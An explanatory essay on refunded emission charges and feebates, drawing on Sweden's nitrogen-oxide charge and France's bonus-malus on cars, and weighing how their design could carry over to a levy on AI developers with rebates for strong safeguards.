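# Feebates and refunded emission charges as models for an AI risk levy with safeguard rebates

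## How a charge that is paid back to the payers works

Under a refunded emission charge, firms pay for each unit of pollution they emit, and the government returns the revenue to those firms as a group. A feebate (from "fee" and "rebate") does something similar for products. Buyers of high-emitting cars pay a fee, for example, and buyers of low-emitting cars get a discount. In both schemes the government keeps little or none of the money, so participants who do worse than some benchmark in effect pay those who do better. Sweden has charged large boilers this way since 1992 for nitrogen oxides (NOx), air pollutants that form in combustion, and France has run a feebate on new cars since 2008. An AI risk levy, which would charge AI developers for the risk they impose on others, could borrow this design. Developers with weak safeguards (testing, filters against misuse, protection of model files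 against theft) would pay, and those with strong safeguards would get a rebate.

### External costs and the Pigouvian tax

All such charges are based on the idea of an external cost, which is a loss that an activity inflicts on outsiders whom nobody compensates. In *The Economics of Welfare*, the economist Arthur Pigou gave factory smoke as one example. In large towns, smoke damaged buildings and vegetables and left households to pay for extra washing, cleaning and artificial light. None of these costs appeared in the factory's accounts, so the owner had little reason to spend money preventing them. Pigou proposed that the state tax activities that harm outsiders and pay bounties for those that benefit them.

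Economists call a tax of this kind Pigouvian. Ideally, its rate equals the damage done by one more unit of pollution. A firm will cut emissions as long as cutting a kilogram costs less than paying the tax on it. The firm will also raise its prices, because making each unit still causes some taxed pollution, and its customers will buy less. The tax therefore lowers pollution by making production cleaner and by reducing how much is produced. Returning the money to the firms that paid it keeps nearly all of the incentive for cleaner production but removes much of the incentive to produce less.

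### The net payment

The refund cannot return to each firm what it paid, because polluting would then be free. It has to be based on something else, which in Sweden is output. *Output-Based Refunding of Emission Payments* (Sterner and Höglund, 2000) sets out the theory.

Let a firm produce q units of output and emit e kilograms per unit. The number e is its emission intensity. At a charge of t per kilogram the firm pays t × e × q. Now add up all the firms: total emissions are E, total output is Q, and the pot of money is t × E. Each firm draws from the pot according to its share of output, q/Q, so its refund is t × E × q/Q. The ratio E/Q is the average intensity of the whole group, with each firm counting in proportion to its output. Call it ē. The refund is then t × ē × q, and subtracting it from the charge leaves

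net payment = t × q × (e − ē)

A firm pays if its intensity is above the average, ē, and receives money if it is below. At ē, the pivot point, it does neither. The payments sum to zero at any rate because e × q and ē × q each add up to E across all firms. The scheme is therefore revenue-neutral apart from running costs.

Suppose three plants pay the current Swedish rate of 50 kronor per kilogram emitted. Together they emit 80,000 kilograms and produce 400 gigawatt-hours (GWh), an average of 200 kilograms per GWh, so each plant receives a refund of 10,000 kronor for every GWh it produces.

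| Plant | Output (GWh) | Intensity (kg/GWh) | Charge (kronor) | Refund (kronor) | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 150 | 750,000 | 1,000,000 | receives 250,000 |
| B | 100 | 250 | 1,250,000 | 1,000,000 | pays 250,000 |
| C | 200 | 200 | 2,000,000 | 2,000,000 | pays nothing |

Plant C emits as much as A and B together but pays nothing, since only the distance of its emission intensity from the average counts. In a list of Swedish plants in Sterner's *NOx Abatement, REP Experience in Sweden* (2011), the boiler with the largest emissions, about 411 tonnes of NOx, also received the most money, about 5.4 million kronor. It produced so much energy that its emission intensity was still below average.

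Suppose plant B fits equipment that cuts its emissions to 200 kilograms per GWh. The average falls to 187.5, and B's net payment drops from 250,000 kronor to 62,500. It doesn't fall to zero because B's own improvement has lowered the average. Plant C has changed nothing and now owes 125,000, while A's receipt falls to 187,500. So a plant loses money if it makes no change while others improve. If all three plants had instead emitted 50 kilograms more per GWh, no payment would have changed, though each plant would still have gained by keeping its own emissions down. At least in a large group, that gain is close to the full charge on every kilogram avoided. Sterner and Höglund-Isaksson (2006), in *Refunded emission payments theory, distribution of costs, and Swedish experience*, describe the incentive as essentially that of a tax so long as there are many producers.

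The Swedish authorities follow the same steps for their nitrogen oxide charge. Plants declare their emissions and useful energy each January, according to *Environmental charge for emissions of nitrogen oxides* from the Swedish EPA (Naturvårdsverket). The agency totals both, deducts its administrative costs and calculates a credit per unit of energy. It collects from the net payers before paying the others. The agency's annual report, *Kväveoxidavgiften* (2025), gives average emissions of 176 kilograms per GWh and a refund of 8.61 kronor per megawatt-hour for 2024. At a charge of 50 kronor per kilogram, a plant broke even at about 172 kilograms per GWh. This was slightly below the average because the agency deducts running costs and a reserve for corrections before refunding the money.

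A feebate on products has nearly the same formula. The ITF (International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental body) writes it as a fixed rate multiplied by the gap between the pivot point and the vehicle's emissions. The timing differs, however. Sweden calculates its average after the year has ended, so charges and refunds balance automatically. Car buyers have to know the fee or rebate before they buy, so the government has to set the pivot point in advance and guess what people will choose. That guess can be wrong. France designed its scheme to cost the state nothing, but it ran at a loss in its first year (D'Haultfoeuille, Givord and Boutin, 2011, *The Environmental Effect of Green Taxation*).

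### Why return the money

One reason to refund the charge is political. A firm under a plain tax pays to clean up and then pays again for whatever pollution remains. Sterner and Höglund note that the burden tends to be heaviest in the first couple of years, when the firm is also buying its equipment, and that is when governments are most likely to back down. D'Haultfoeuille and colleagues give an example of how fragile such taxes can be. The French parliament adopted a carbon tax of 17 euros per ton in December 2009, but the Constitutional Court struck it down. The government did not replace it because it was so unpopular.

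With a refund, the industry as a whole pays only for cutting its emissions, so a government can set a much higher rate. Skogsindustrierna and Energiföretagen Sverige (2023), the trade associations of the forest and energy industries, whose members pay the charge, wrote to the Swedish climate and environment minister that the refund had helped to make so high a charge possible. They were arguing against a proposal to turn the charge into an ordinary tax, so they had a strong incentive to praise the refund. A comparison with France also supports the point, though two countries are limited evidence. France had a NOx tax without Sweden's refund by output, and according to Sterner and Höglund its rate was less than 1% of the Swedish one.

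Refunding also divides the opposition to the charge. Sterner argues that firms with low emissions gain from a higher rate and will lobby for it, which weakens the lobby for a lower one. These firms may be a minority. In 2024, Naturvårdsverket paid money to 113 production units and collected it from 302. Large, clean units pull the output-weighted average down, leaving most of the smaller ones above it.

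The other reason for refunding is competition with firms outside the scheme. Sweden could not charge every source of NOx because monitoring small boilers was too expensive. A tax on large boilers without a refund would have put their owners at a disadvantage to firms with small boilers and to foreign rivals, and encouraged companies to run small boilers instead. With the refund, the average charged plant pays nothing on balance, so the charged plants as a group face little disadvantage beyond what they spend on abatement. A dirty plant is still at a disadvantage to cleaner plants in the scheme and to exempt plants outside it.

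### What the refund gives up

The refund grows with output, so it subsidizes output. In the example, plant C would pay a charge of 10,000 kronor for one more GWh under a plain tax. With the refund, and taking the average as given, it would pay nothing on net. Plant A would earn 2,500 kronor for each extra GWh, although that GWh adds 150 kilograms of NOx to the air.

Fischer (2001), in *Rebating Environmental Policy Revenues*, models a typical firm in a competitive industry that pays a charge equal to the damage its emissions do. Under a plain tax, the price of the product covers the cost of making it plus the charge on the remaining pollution. When the charge is refunded in proportion to output, the typical firm's refund equals its charge. Customers then pay for the cleaner equipment but not for the remaining damage, so they buy more than under a tax. For a given charge, firms become just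 as clean per unit as under a tax, but total emissions are higher. To reach the same total, a regulator has to push emissions per unit down further, which requires more expensive abatement. Fischer expects this loss to be much larger in the long run than in the short run.

How much the lost effect on output matters depends on how large the charge is relative to other production costs. For Swedish NOx, the charge was small. Sterner and Höglund estimate that a plain tax at the Swedish rate would have been less than 10% of the cost of producing energy and, under their assumption about how electricity demand responds to prices, would have reduced output by only 2–3%. Most of the available emission reductions were from cleaner boilers anyway. They warn that for greenhouse gases the lost effect on output may be very important. The subsidy can also do some good. If a plain tax would only move production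 to equally dirty competitors outside the scheme, the subsidy can keep that production inside without harming the environment.

Refunded charges also face an objection of principle. A plain tax treats clean air as society's property and makes polluters pay for all their use of it. A refunded charge makes the industry pay for abatement but not, as a group, for the pollution that remains. Sterner and Höglund concede that this falls short of the polluter-pays principle, and add that ordinary emission standards do too.

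### What an AI risk levy would put in the formula

For AI, a safety score would replace intensity, with a higher number meaning more risk, and a measure of a developer's size, such as revenue, computing power (compute) or use, would replace output. Existing tax proposals offer many possible measures of size. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026), which counts catastrophic risk among AI's possible external costs, surveys proposals to tax compute, AI services and tokens (the fragments of text that models process). *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) lists taxes on data-centre electricity and on the number of calculations each company runs. A safety score is harder to define than a measure of size. Because the formula uses only the difference e − ē, adding the same number to every score changes no payment, so nobody needs to know which score means zero risk. But the gaps between scores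 must correspond to differences in risk. Fifty kilograms of NOx is the same amount of gas at every plant, whereas a ranking of developers from safest to least safe doesn't show how far apart they are. The choice of size measure also matters, because the refund subsidises whatever is measured. A refund by compute would pay developers with better-than-average scores to use more compute, which could add to the risk if larger training runs are themselves a source of it.

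### The competing designs

Economists have studied several other ways to return the money, which affect firms differently. *Intensity-based Rebating of Emissions Pricing Revenues* compares five of them at the same emission price. A refund that rewards cuts in emission intensity and grows with output lowers intensity the most, while a refund proportional to abatement reduces output the most. Heimvik and Amundsen (2024), in *Refunded NOx-Emission Payments Scheme*, compare two refund rules for NOx and prefer a refund based on emission reductions where a plain tax or a quota is not available.

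The main choice for an AI levy is among four designs. The first refunds the charge according to output, and its supporters accept the resulting output subsidy in exchange for a charge high enough to change behaviour. The second refunds it according to spending, as in Norway, where a business-run fund uses the fees to pay part of the cost of equipment that cuts NOx. The third is a tradable performance standard, in which the regulator sets an average emissions intensity and firms that do better than it sell credits to firms that do worse. Only the fourth, a fixed number of tradable permits, lets the regulator set total pollution in advance.

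## The case for refunds by output: Sweden's nitrogen-oxide charge

Sweden's charge on nitrogen oxides provides the best evidence for refunding by output. It combined a high rate with careful measurement, and it has run for more than thirty years. Between 1992 and 2007, the plants that paid it halved their emissions per unit of energy. The charge's contribution to that drop is harder to determine because the same plants also had to meet emission limits. Emissions per unit of energy have stopped improving since about 2015.

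### Why Sweden chose a refund

In the 1980s NOx was helping to acidify Sweden's soils and over-fertilise its waters, and the country aimed to cut emissions by 30% between 1980 and 1995. From 1988 regional authorities set an emission limit for each combustion plant. *Innovation effects of the Swedish NOx charge* (Höglund-Isaksson and Sterner, 2010) reports that these limits soon looked too weak to reach the target, so in 1990 parliament added a charge of 40 kronor per kilogram, starting in 1992. The OECD's *The Swedish Tax on Nitrogen Oxide Emissions* describes the charge as a supplement to existing rules, meant to speed up investment in cleaner combustion and abatement equipment.

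The refund arose because NOx emissions were hard to measure. Almost all the sulphur in a plant's exhaust comes from the fuel, which makes sulphur emissions fairly easy to predict. NOx also forms from nitrogen in the air, and the amount depends on temperature, pressure and air supply in ways that are hard to calculate. To charge for it accurately, the state needed continuous monitoring at every plant. In the first five years, monitoring cost 140,000 to 193,000 kronor per plant per year. A boiler producing 10 gigawatt-hours (GWh) a year with average emissions for 1992 would have owed about 163,000 kronor, so measuring its emissions could have cost as much as the charge.

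Parliament therefore limited the charge to plants that produced at least 50 GWh of useful energy a year. Without a refund, an average plant just above that line would have owed over 800,000 kronor a year more than one just below it. The refund removed most of this gap and softened opposition from the plants' owners. When the threshold fell to 40 GWh in 1996, 16 plants that produced between 50 and 70 GWh and reported no abatement equipment joined the scheme for the first time. Höglund-Isaksson and Sterner suspect that several of them had been holding production just under 50 GWh to stay out despite the refund, partly to avoid the cost of monitoring. Together, the 16 plants accounted for only 2.5% of the larger plants' emissions.

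A refund by output was workable because the plants had a common product, useful energy, and because no owner ever produced more than 12% of the total, so none could shift the average much.

Höglund-Isaksson and Sterner add that the much lower French charge had no measurable effect on NOx emissions. But France also did not require continuous monitoring, and it spent the revenue on subsidies for abatement equipment and research. The comparison shows that a tiny charge with poor measurement achieves little, which is a weaker point than their claim that the refund made a high rate possible.

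### The rules and the yearly cycle

The main rules are in the Swedish Code of Statutes, under *The Environmental Charge on Emissions of Nitrogen Oxides in Energy Production Act* (1990). The Act applies separately to each production unit, meaning a boiler, gas turbine or stationary engine. Parliament has lowered the size threshold twice and raised the charge rate once.

| Period | Threshold (GWh a year) | Rate (kronor per kg) | Units charged |
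|---|---|---|---|
| 1992–1995 | 50 | 40 | 182–210 |
| 1996 | 40 | 40 | 274 |
| 1997–2007 | 25 | 40 | 364–427 |
| 2008–2024 | 25 | 50 | 381–475 |

The cycle starts with a calendar year of continuous measurement. If an approved monitor fails, the operator may fill in up to 1,440 hours of missing data a year, using 1.5 times the emissions measured under comparable conditions. Beyond that limit, or without an approved monitor, the Act applies a standard value of 0.25 grams of NOx per megajoule of fuel. That is 900 kilograms per GWh of fuel, about five times what the average plant emitted per GWh of useful energy in 2024. Operators therefore have a strong financial reason to keep their monitors working. The unit with the highest recorded emission intensity in 2024 had used the standard value for the whole year.

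At least once a year, an accredited laboratory takes parallel measurements to check the plant's own. Declarations are due by 25 January. The Swedish EPA sends out payment orders in early September, and operators have until 1 October to pay. The agency also audits some plants each year, mostly on site. Either side can reopen the figures for up to six years.

In 2024 the scheme covered 415 units at 288 plants. Naturvårdsverket charged them about 573 million kronor, kept 11 million for its own costs and returned about 561 million. It also set aside a reserve for corrections, which was roughly covered by the reserve carried over from the previous year. Running costs were about 2% of revenue, up from less than 1% in the scheme's earlier years.

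A plant can also increase its refund, which depends on useful energy, by getting more heat out of the same fuel. Flue-gas condensers do this by recovering heat from the exhaust, without affecting NOx. The share of plants with one rose from 4% in 1995 to 34% in 2007, though saving fuel would have been worthwhile even without the refund.

### What the plants did

Naturvårdsverket has surveyed the plants' equipment every year since 1992. That year, 12 of 182 plants, or 7%, reported any technology to reduce NOx. The share rose to 62% in 1993 and 72% by 1995. It dropped to 60% when the threshold fell in 1997 and many smaller plants joined, but was back at about 70% by 2000. There is no earlier trend to compare with, but plants installed equipment soon after joining on both occasions, so the scheme was probably part of the reason.

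Most of the plants chose the cheaper options. By 2007 nearly half had altered the combustion itself, for example by feeding cooled exhaust gas back into the furnace to lower the flame temperature. A third sprayed ammonia or urea into the hot gases (selective non-catalytic reduction, or SNCR). Only 6% had the catalytic version, which removes more NOx but is bulky and expensive. *Refunded emission payments and diffusion of NOx abatement technologies in Sweden* (Bonilla, Coria and colleagues, 2015) examines when plants adopted each type. Plants with a higher net charge were more likely to install equipment that cleans the exhaust after combustion, but no more likely to adopt the other types. However, all the plants faced the same rate per kilogram, so this doesn't show whether the rate itself helped to spread the other techniques.

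Average emission intensity fell from 407 kilograms per GWh in 1992 to 205 in 2007, with the steepest fall in the first few years. Total emissions fell much less, from about 15,000 tonnes to 13,600, because the charged plants produced far more energy, partly as a result of the lower thresholds. At the 1992 intensity, the plants would have emitted about 27,000 tonnes of NOx in 2007.

An average can also fall because clean new plants join the scheme. To see whether existing plants improved, Höglund-Isaksson and Sterner looked at 137 large plants that were in the scheme in both 1992–93 and 2006–07. About three quarters had lowered their intensity, including every plant that started above 600 kilograms per GWh. Where intensity rose, a common reason was a switch to fuels that contain more nitrogen, such as unsorted waste and recycled wood. Some plants may have switched because of the cost of emitting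 carbon.

A survey of 114 plants found that about a third of the emission cuts between 1992 and 1996 cost little or nothing. Operators achieved these cuts by trimming, which means adjusting the air supply and other boiler settings to reduce NOx. Höglund-Isaksson estimated that the emission intensity 55 energy-sector plants could reach at no cost fell from 557 kilograms per GWh in 1991 to about 300 in 1996. She found no significant change of this kind in the pulp and paper industry or the chemical and food industries.

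Some of these savings had been available before 1992, but operators couldn't see them without monitors. The charge gave operators a reason to look for savings, and the compulsory monitors let them see what each adjustment did. The Swedish data can't be used to separate the two effects, because the charge and the monitors were introduced together at every charged plant. If something similar is true of AI developers, compulsory testing might bring part of a levy's benefit before anyone pays.

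### How much the charge caused

The emission limits of 1988 remained in force, so some of these investments would have happened without the charge. Of 162 measures that reduced NOx, operators surveyed said they would not have carried out 47% without the charge. They attributed 22% mainly to the limits and 31% mainly to other aims, such as saving money or meeting limits on sulphur dioxide. The percentages are rough because they rely on the operators' own accounts of their motives. By those accounts, the charge was the largest single cause, but more than half of the measures were mainly due to other causes.

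Measured emissions suggest that the charge had a somewhat larger effect. At 73 plants for which Naturvårdsverket collected both actual emission intensity and the legal limit, intensity was on average 40% below the limit. Plants with lenient limits emitted about as little as plants with strict ones. A limit gives a plant no reason to cut emissions further once it complies, so something else must have driven the extra cuts, and the charge is the obvious candidate.

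Recovery boilers, in which pulp mills burn used cooking liquor to recover chemicals, provide a rough comparison group because Parliament exempted them from the charge. They cause most of what Sweden counts as industrial process emissions. Naturvårdsverket's *Förslag till förändrad NOx-avgift*, a plan for reforming the charge, reports that process emissions from pulp and paper were 7% higher in 2020 than in 1990. Pulp production rose by 21%, so emissions per tonne of pulp fell by perhaps a tenth, while intensity inside the scheme fell by more than half. The agency attributes the difference to the lack of a charge on process emissions. That is probably part of the explanation, but suppliers also have fewer proven technologies for recovery boilers, so these boilers would likely have lagged behind even with a charge.

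The charge worked better in some industries than in others. In theory, a plant should keep cutting emissions until avoiding another kilogram would cost as much as paying the charge on it. Höglund-Isaksson estimated that point for each industry and compared it with what the plants had reached by 1996.

| Sector | Predicted intensity (kg/GWh) | Actual intensity (kg/GWh) |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | 300 | 289 |
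| Pulp and paper | 250 | 336 |
| Chemicals and food | 100 | 235 |

Energy companies slightly exceeded the prediction, while companies in other industries fell well short of it. Energy is the first group's main product, and many of its plants have public owners with their own environmental aims. For a food manufacturer or a paper mill, the boiler is secondary to the main business, and managers may have had more urgent concerns than a charge on its emissions.

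### What it cost

Höglund used the same survey to estimate a total cost of 25 to 40 kronor per kilogram of NOx avoided in the first five years. Abatement made up about half of this and monitoring about a fifth. Another 23% was estimated damage from other pollutants, such as ammonia and carbon monoxide, which some NOx measures increase. Administration by the plants and the agency came to about 3%.

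The output subsidy, the main theoretical objection to this kind of refund, also accounted for only about 3%, or roughly one krona per kilogram. This fits the earlier finding that the charge was small relative to the cost of producing energy. The scheme as a whole passes a cost-benefit test if avoiding a kilogram of NOx is worth at least 40 kronor to society. Höglund-Isaksson and Sterner assume that it is, taking the charge as the minimum value, so their conclusion depends on that assumption.

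### A reason to keep know-how secret

The refund has another drawback that these figures don't show. A plant loses money when its neighbours improve, so it has a reason to keep useful discoveries to itself. In the three-plant example above, plant A received a net 250,000 kronor because it emitted 150 kilograms per GWh when the average was 200. If A taught the other two plants how to reach 150, its net payment would fall to zero. Under a plain tax, A would pay 750,000 kronor whatever the others did, so sharing would not change what it owed.

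A patent reduces the problem, because the inventor can sell a licence and recover some of what it loses. But trimming, which produced the cheapest cuts, depends mostly on experience that nobody can patent. Outside suppliers of equipment have no refund to protect, so their incentive is about the same as under a tax. Höglund-Isaksson and Sterner derive all this from a model and have no direct evidence that Swedish plants withheld anything. The large plants that reported no abatement equipment still improved by about 3% a year from 1997 to 2007, so know-how of some kind was accumulating. The concern would be more serious for AI, because a method that makes one developer's models safer could often work for its rivals' too.

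The evidence on how the charge affected invention is weak. Swedish inventors filed 0.22 patent applications per million inhabitants a year for NOx technology between 1988 and 1993, and only 0.07 afterwards. The higher rate coincided with both the limits and the charge, but applications peaked in the same years in Germany, Switzerland and several other countries. The charged plants emit less than 1% of the NOx from power plants and industrial boilers in 19 EU countries, so they are unlikely to have had much effect on an international market.

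### The slowdown

In 2024 emission intensity was 176 kilograms per GWh, about 57% lower than at the start. It had already fallen to 171 by 2015, reached a low of 167 in 2020, and then rose slightly. Naturvårdsverket describes the trend as stagnation.

Inflation may be part of the explanation, because it has made the charge cheaper in real terms. The rate stayed at 40 kronor from 1992 to 2008, and the Act does not link it to prices. Even in the first five years it averaged only about 36 kronor in 1990 money. Intensity fell no faster after the rate rose to 50 kronor in 2008, dropping by 15% in the next seven years compared with 17% in the previous seven. But the increase mostly made up for past inflation, and the cheap ways to cut emissions had already been used, so the later fall might have been smaller without it.

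Raising the rate again would be the simplest remedy, but the refund, which helped Sweden start with a high rate three decades ago, now makes an increase harder. In 2024 the pulp and paper industry paid about 43 million kronor net and the wood industry 23 million, while heat and power companies received 35 million and waste incinerators 17 million. A higher rate would widen these gaps. Naturvårdsverket gives this as a reason to leave the rate alone for now, especially while it is trying to bring more pulp-mill boilers into the scheme.

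### Proposals for a tax or a smaller refund

In 2017 an official inquiry, Förbränningsskatteutredningen, examined whether to replace the charge with a tax, which would have ended the refund. Its report, *Brännheta skatter! Bör avfallsförbränning och utsläpp av kväveoxider från energiproduktion beskattas?*, drafted two versions of a tax law but did not recommend either. It held that the choice between a stronger effect on emissions and the distribution of the costs was political. Erik Thornström, the energy industry's expert on the inquiry, disagreed. In *Särskilt yttrande av experten Erik Thornström*, he argued that the inquiry had not shown a tax to be more effective or more efficient than the existing charge.

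Naturvårdsverket later proposed returning 60% of the revenue and leaving the rest to the state. In the formula from the previous section, the net payment would become t × q × (e − 0.6ē). At 2024 levels, a plant would then break even at about 106 kilograms per GWh, down from about 172, and many plants that now receive money would have to pay. The agency decided against an immediate tax because it expected little acceptance and because covering every source would require much more administration.

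Its main argument for a smaller refund, that the full refund weakens the incentive to cut emissions, is doubtful for equipment. For a plant that produces a small share of the total, each kilogram avoided saves almost the full 50 kronor whether the state returns all of the money or none of it. The agency's own analysis also attributes the effect on technical measures to the charge, and a more general effect on production and investment to the refund. A smaller refund would make energy from combustion more expensive, so plants would sell less of it, but that effect was small to begin with. A review of an earlier plan for a reduced refund, which Naturvårdsverket published, similarly found that the change would tend to reduce emissions, but by much less than the plan estimated.

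The other half of the proposal, ending the exemption for recovery boilers and similar units, would probably matter more. It would raise the charge's coverage of NOx emissions from industry, power and district heating from just under 30% to about 50%, while adding only some 30 units to the 400 or so already in the scheme. For the first five years, the new units would have a separate pool, so their payments would return to boilers of the same kind. Skogsindustrierna rejected the whole proposal. It argued that permits already regulate these emissions, that SNCR raises safety problems in recovery boilers, and that the agency had overestimated what the mills could do. It also wanted separate pools for different industries.

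The government announced in its autumn 2024 budget bill that it would extend the charge to the boilers. The Swedish EPA's *Impact assessment of amendments to Regulations NFS 2016:13 on measuring equipment* (2025) set out smaller changes to the monitoring rules, planned for January 2026. Operators would test the accuracy of their instruments across the measuring range every year instead of every three years, at about 7,500 kronor per test. The rules would also relax the permitted error for very low readings, since a fixed percentage is hardest to meet at the cleanest plants.

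Recovery boilers were exempt in 1992 because few had continuous monitors and because nobody had settled how to count their useful energy. A recovery boiler produces steam, but its main purpose is to regenerate chemicals, and some of the fuel's energy ends up in those chemicals. Nearly all of these boilers now have monitors, and the agency proposes to count the energy in the chemicals along with the steam. An AI levy with refunds by output would have the same measurement problem from the start, because there is no obvious unit of output shared by a company that sells chatbot subscriptions and one that gives its models away.

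## The case for taxing and rebating products: France's bonus-malus on cars

A feebate aimed at buyers avoids two of the problems Sweden faced. It needs no common measure of output, because each car sold counts as one unit, and no monitor on every source of pollution, because the charge depends on each model's official emissions figure. France could therefore move quickly. It announced its bonus-malus on 25 October 2007, and the first rebates applied to cars ordered six weeks later.

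One argument for charging buyers when they choose a car is that their choice fixes how much carbon dioxide (CO2) it will emit per kilometre for the rest of its life. The ITF adds that buyers tend to undervalue future fuel savings, which a fee or rebate on the invoice can correct. But *Disentangling Sources of Vehicle Emissions Reduction in France* (D'Haultfœuille, Durrmeyer and Février, 2016) found that French buyers fully accounted for future fuel costs. A third argument is that a feebate rewards carmakers for redesigning their models to emit less.

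French buyers responded more strongly than the government had expected. But the rebates also led more people to buy new cars, which may have raised total emissions.

### The 2008 schedule and the shift in sales

The formula in the first section has a single pivot point, but France's scheme had a neutral band from 131 to 160 grams of CO2 per kilometre, with payments that changed in steps on either side.

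| CO2 (g/km) | Rebate or fee | Average price in 2007 (€) | Share of sales in 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 61–100 | €1,000 rebate | 12,500 | 0.0% |
| 101–120 | €700 rebate | 15,500 | 18.4% |
| 121–130 | €200 rebate | 19,000 | 10.2% |
| 131–160 | none | 19,000–23,000 | 45.4% |
| 161–165 | €200 fee | 23,500 | 3.2% |
| 166–200 | €750 fee | 29,000 | 15.9% |
| 201–250 | €1,600 fee | 40,000 | 5.0% |
| over 250 | €2,600 fee | 60,500 | 1.9% |

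The schedule also offered €5,000 for cars at or below 60 grams, but nobody bought one in 2008.

Sales of high-emitting cars jumped in December 2007, as buyers hurried to register them before the fees began in January. The market then shifted quickly towards cleaner cars. Cars emitting 101–120 grams of CO2 per kilometre went from about 20% of sales at the end of 2007 to nearly 50% at the start of 2009, while the share of those emitting 166–200 grams fell from nearly 15% to 5%. The rebate for the first group was only about 4.7% of the list price, and the fee for the second only about 2.6%. D'Haultfoeuille and colleagues doubt that price alone could explain so large a shift.

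Average emissions of new cars changed much less than market shares did. From March 2008 to January 2009, emissions were about 5% below their earlier trend. Many buyers probably made only a small change, such as choosing a car that emitted 120 grams over one that emitted 121 or 122.

### Estimating the effect on total emissions

To find the effect on total emissions, D'Haultfoeuille and colleagues had to estimate what people would have bought, and how far they would have driven, without the feebate. The French carmakers' association supplied records of every new car registered between January 2003 and January 2009, with the car's characteristics and the owner's age, occupation and town. A 2007 national transport survey provided the distances that different kinds of household drove. They left out company cars because they had no data on how far these were driven. They compared September–November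 2007 with March–May 2008 and skipped the months between because the December rush and the slump that followed would have distorted the result.

The first step was to estimate how driving responds to its cost, because a car that uses less fuel is cheaper to drive, so its owner tends to drive further (the rebound effect). When the cost per kilometre fell by 1%, people drove about 0.5% more.

The second step was to model demand, with each household either choosing one of about 950 types of new car or buying none. The researchers looked at how sales of each type changed between the two periods, allowed for the rise in fuel prices, and estimated a separate effect for each rebate and fee. Relative to cars in the neutral band, the €700 rebate roughly doubled sales, but the €200 rebate had no measurable effect. The €200 and €750 fees each cut sales by about a quarter. The two largest fees cut sales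 by only about 14%, perhaps because they fell on expensive cars whose buyers could easily afford the fees.

In the third step, the researchers removed these effects from the spring 2008 figures to estimate what sales would have been without the feebate. They found that the feebate had lowered the average emissions of new cars by 3.9% and raised the number sold by 13.2%. Actual sales rose by 13.4% between the two periods, so they attributed nearly all of the increase to the feebate. This result depends on the assumption that nothing besides the feebate and fuel prices changed the general demand for cars over those six months.

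Combined with the survey data, these results imply that households' total car emissions rose by about 168,000 tonnes per quarter, or 1.2%. The table breaks down this increase. The long-run column shows quarterly emissions once the whole fleet has turned over, which takes about 20 years, if people keep buying cars as they did in spring 2008.

| Effect on quarterly emissions (thousand tonnes of CO2) | Short run | Long run |
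|---|---|---|
| Cleaner mix of new cars | −80 | −895 |
| Extra driving because fuel costs less per km | +6 | +496 |
| More cars on the road | +10 | +1,691 |
| Manufacturing of the extra cars | +232 | +232 |
| Total if cars last as long as before | +168 | +1,524 |
| Change in how long owners keep their cars | – | −495 |
| Total with that change | – | +1,030 |

In the short run, the feebate would have reduced total CO2 emissions if not for manufacturing, which releases about 5.5 tonnes of CO2 per tonne of car. The extra cars add little CO2 from driving at first because many replace older, dirtier ones.

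In the long run, emissions depend most on the size of the fleet. If cars last as long as before, a 13.2% rise in sales eventually makes the fleet 13.2% larger, and households' car emissions rise by 13.7%. If owners instead replace rebated cars sooner and keep cars that were charged a fee for longer, the fleet grows by 8.4% and emissions by 9.3%.

An AI feebate that made safer models cheaper could have a similar effect. Customers would switch to the safer models, but they might also use AI more, and the extra use could raise total risk even though each use was less risky.

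### How reliable the estimate is

D'Haultfoeuille and colleagues ran a placebo test by applying the same method to 2006 and 2007, as if the feebate had begun a year earlier. A sound method should find no effect. The estimated short-run change was −12,500 tonnes per quarter, and neither this nor the long-run estimates differed significantly from zero. Several effects on individual emission classes were statistically significant, but they were far smaller than those for 2008. The test makes it less likely that an existing trend produced the result, but it can't rule out some other event in early 2008 that raised car sales.

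The long-run estimate depends heavily on how far people would drive the extra cars. The researchers calculate that the increase in emissions would disappear if people drove each car 8–13% less than they would have without the feebate. Total driving would then still grow by about 2%, which they consider implausibly little because the number of cars grows so much more. But a household that buys a second car doesn't usually double its driving, so fleet size may be a poor guide to distance. The estimate also assumes that the high sales of spring 2008 would continue. If some buyers simply bought earlier than planned, the model overstates both the future fleet and the extra manufacturing.

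These figures come from the 2011 working paper. In the 2014 *Economic Journal* version, D'Haultfoeuille and colleagues also conclude that the scheme shifted sales considerably towards cars with rebates but increased emissions overall. By contrast, an OECD working paper, *Les politiques de taxes environmentales sont-elles utiles* (2021), estimates that the scheme's first year saved 4.8 million tonnes of CO2 over the cars' lifetimes. It still concludes that the first year did more harm than good, after counting local air pollution, lost revenue and the effects on buyers and carmakers.

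Defenders of feebates reply that studies of the first year miss the main benefit, which is that carmakers develop lower-emitting cars. Carmakers had about two months' notice, and a modified model needs several months to pass certification. Consistent with this, D'Haultfoeuille and colleagues found that the average emissions of the models on sale did not change abruptly in 2008 and that engine patenting did not speed up. According to the ITF, the investments that feebates encourage eventually cut CO2 by 10 to 20 times as much as short-term estimates suggest. That multiple is hard to apply to France in 2008, because the main short-term estimate there is an increase in emissions.

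The 2011 study includes a rough test of this reply. If the feebate had led carmakers to cut every model's emissions by 5%, about as much as the average for models on sale fell between January 2003 and July 2008, the long-run increase would shrink from 1,030,000 tonnes per quarter to 757,000, or from 1,524,000 to 1,230,000 if cars last as long as before. At that rate, carmakers would have to cut emissions by roughly a fifth to a quarter to eliminate the increase. Improvements of that size are possible over 20 years, but it would be difficult to show that a French feebate had caused them, because the European Commission also announced emission standards for new cars across Europe in 2007.

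The researchers simulated a less generous schedule, with rebates of €700, €200 and nothing in place of €1,000, €700 and €200. Sales would have grown much less, and the long-run effect on emissions would have been close to zero. But the benefit from a cleaner mix of cars would also have fallen, from 895,000 tonnes per quarter to 155,000. In 2010 the government cut the rebates to €700, €500 and €100 and tightened the emission thresholds.

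### Did the feebate change what buyers wanted?

The large response to small payments suggests the feebate may have worked partly by changing buyers' preferences. In the 2016 companion study, D'Haultfœuille and colleagues divided buyers into 18 groups by age, income and type of area, and estimated how much each group cared about a car's CO2 emissions in each period. They then recalculated the 2008 market without the change in preferences, without the feebate's payments, and with fuel prices at their 2003 level.

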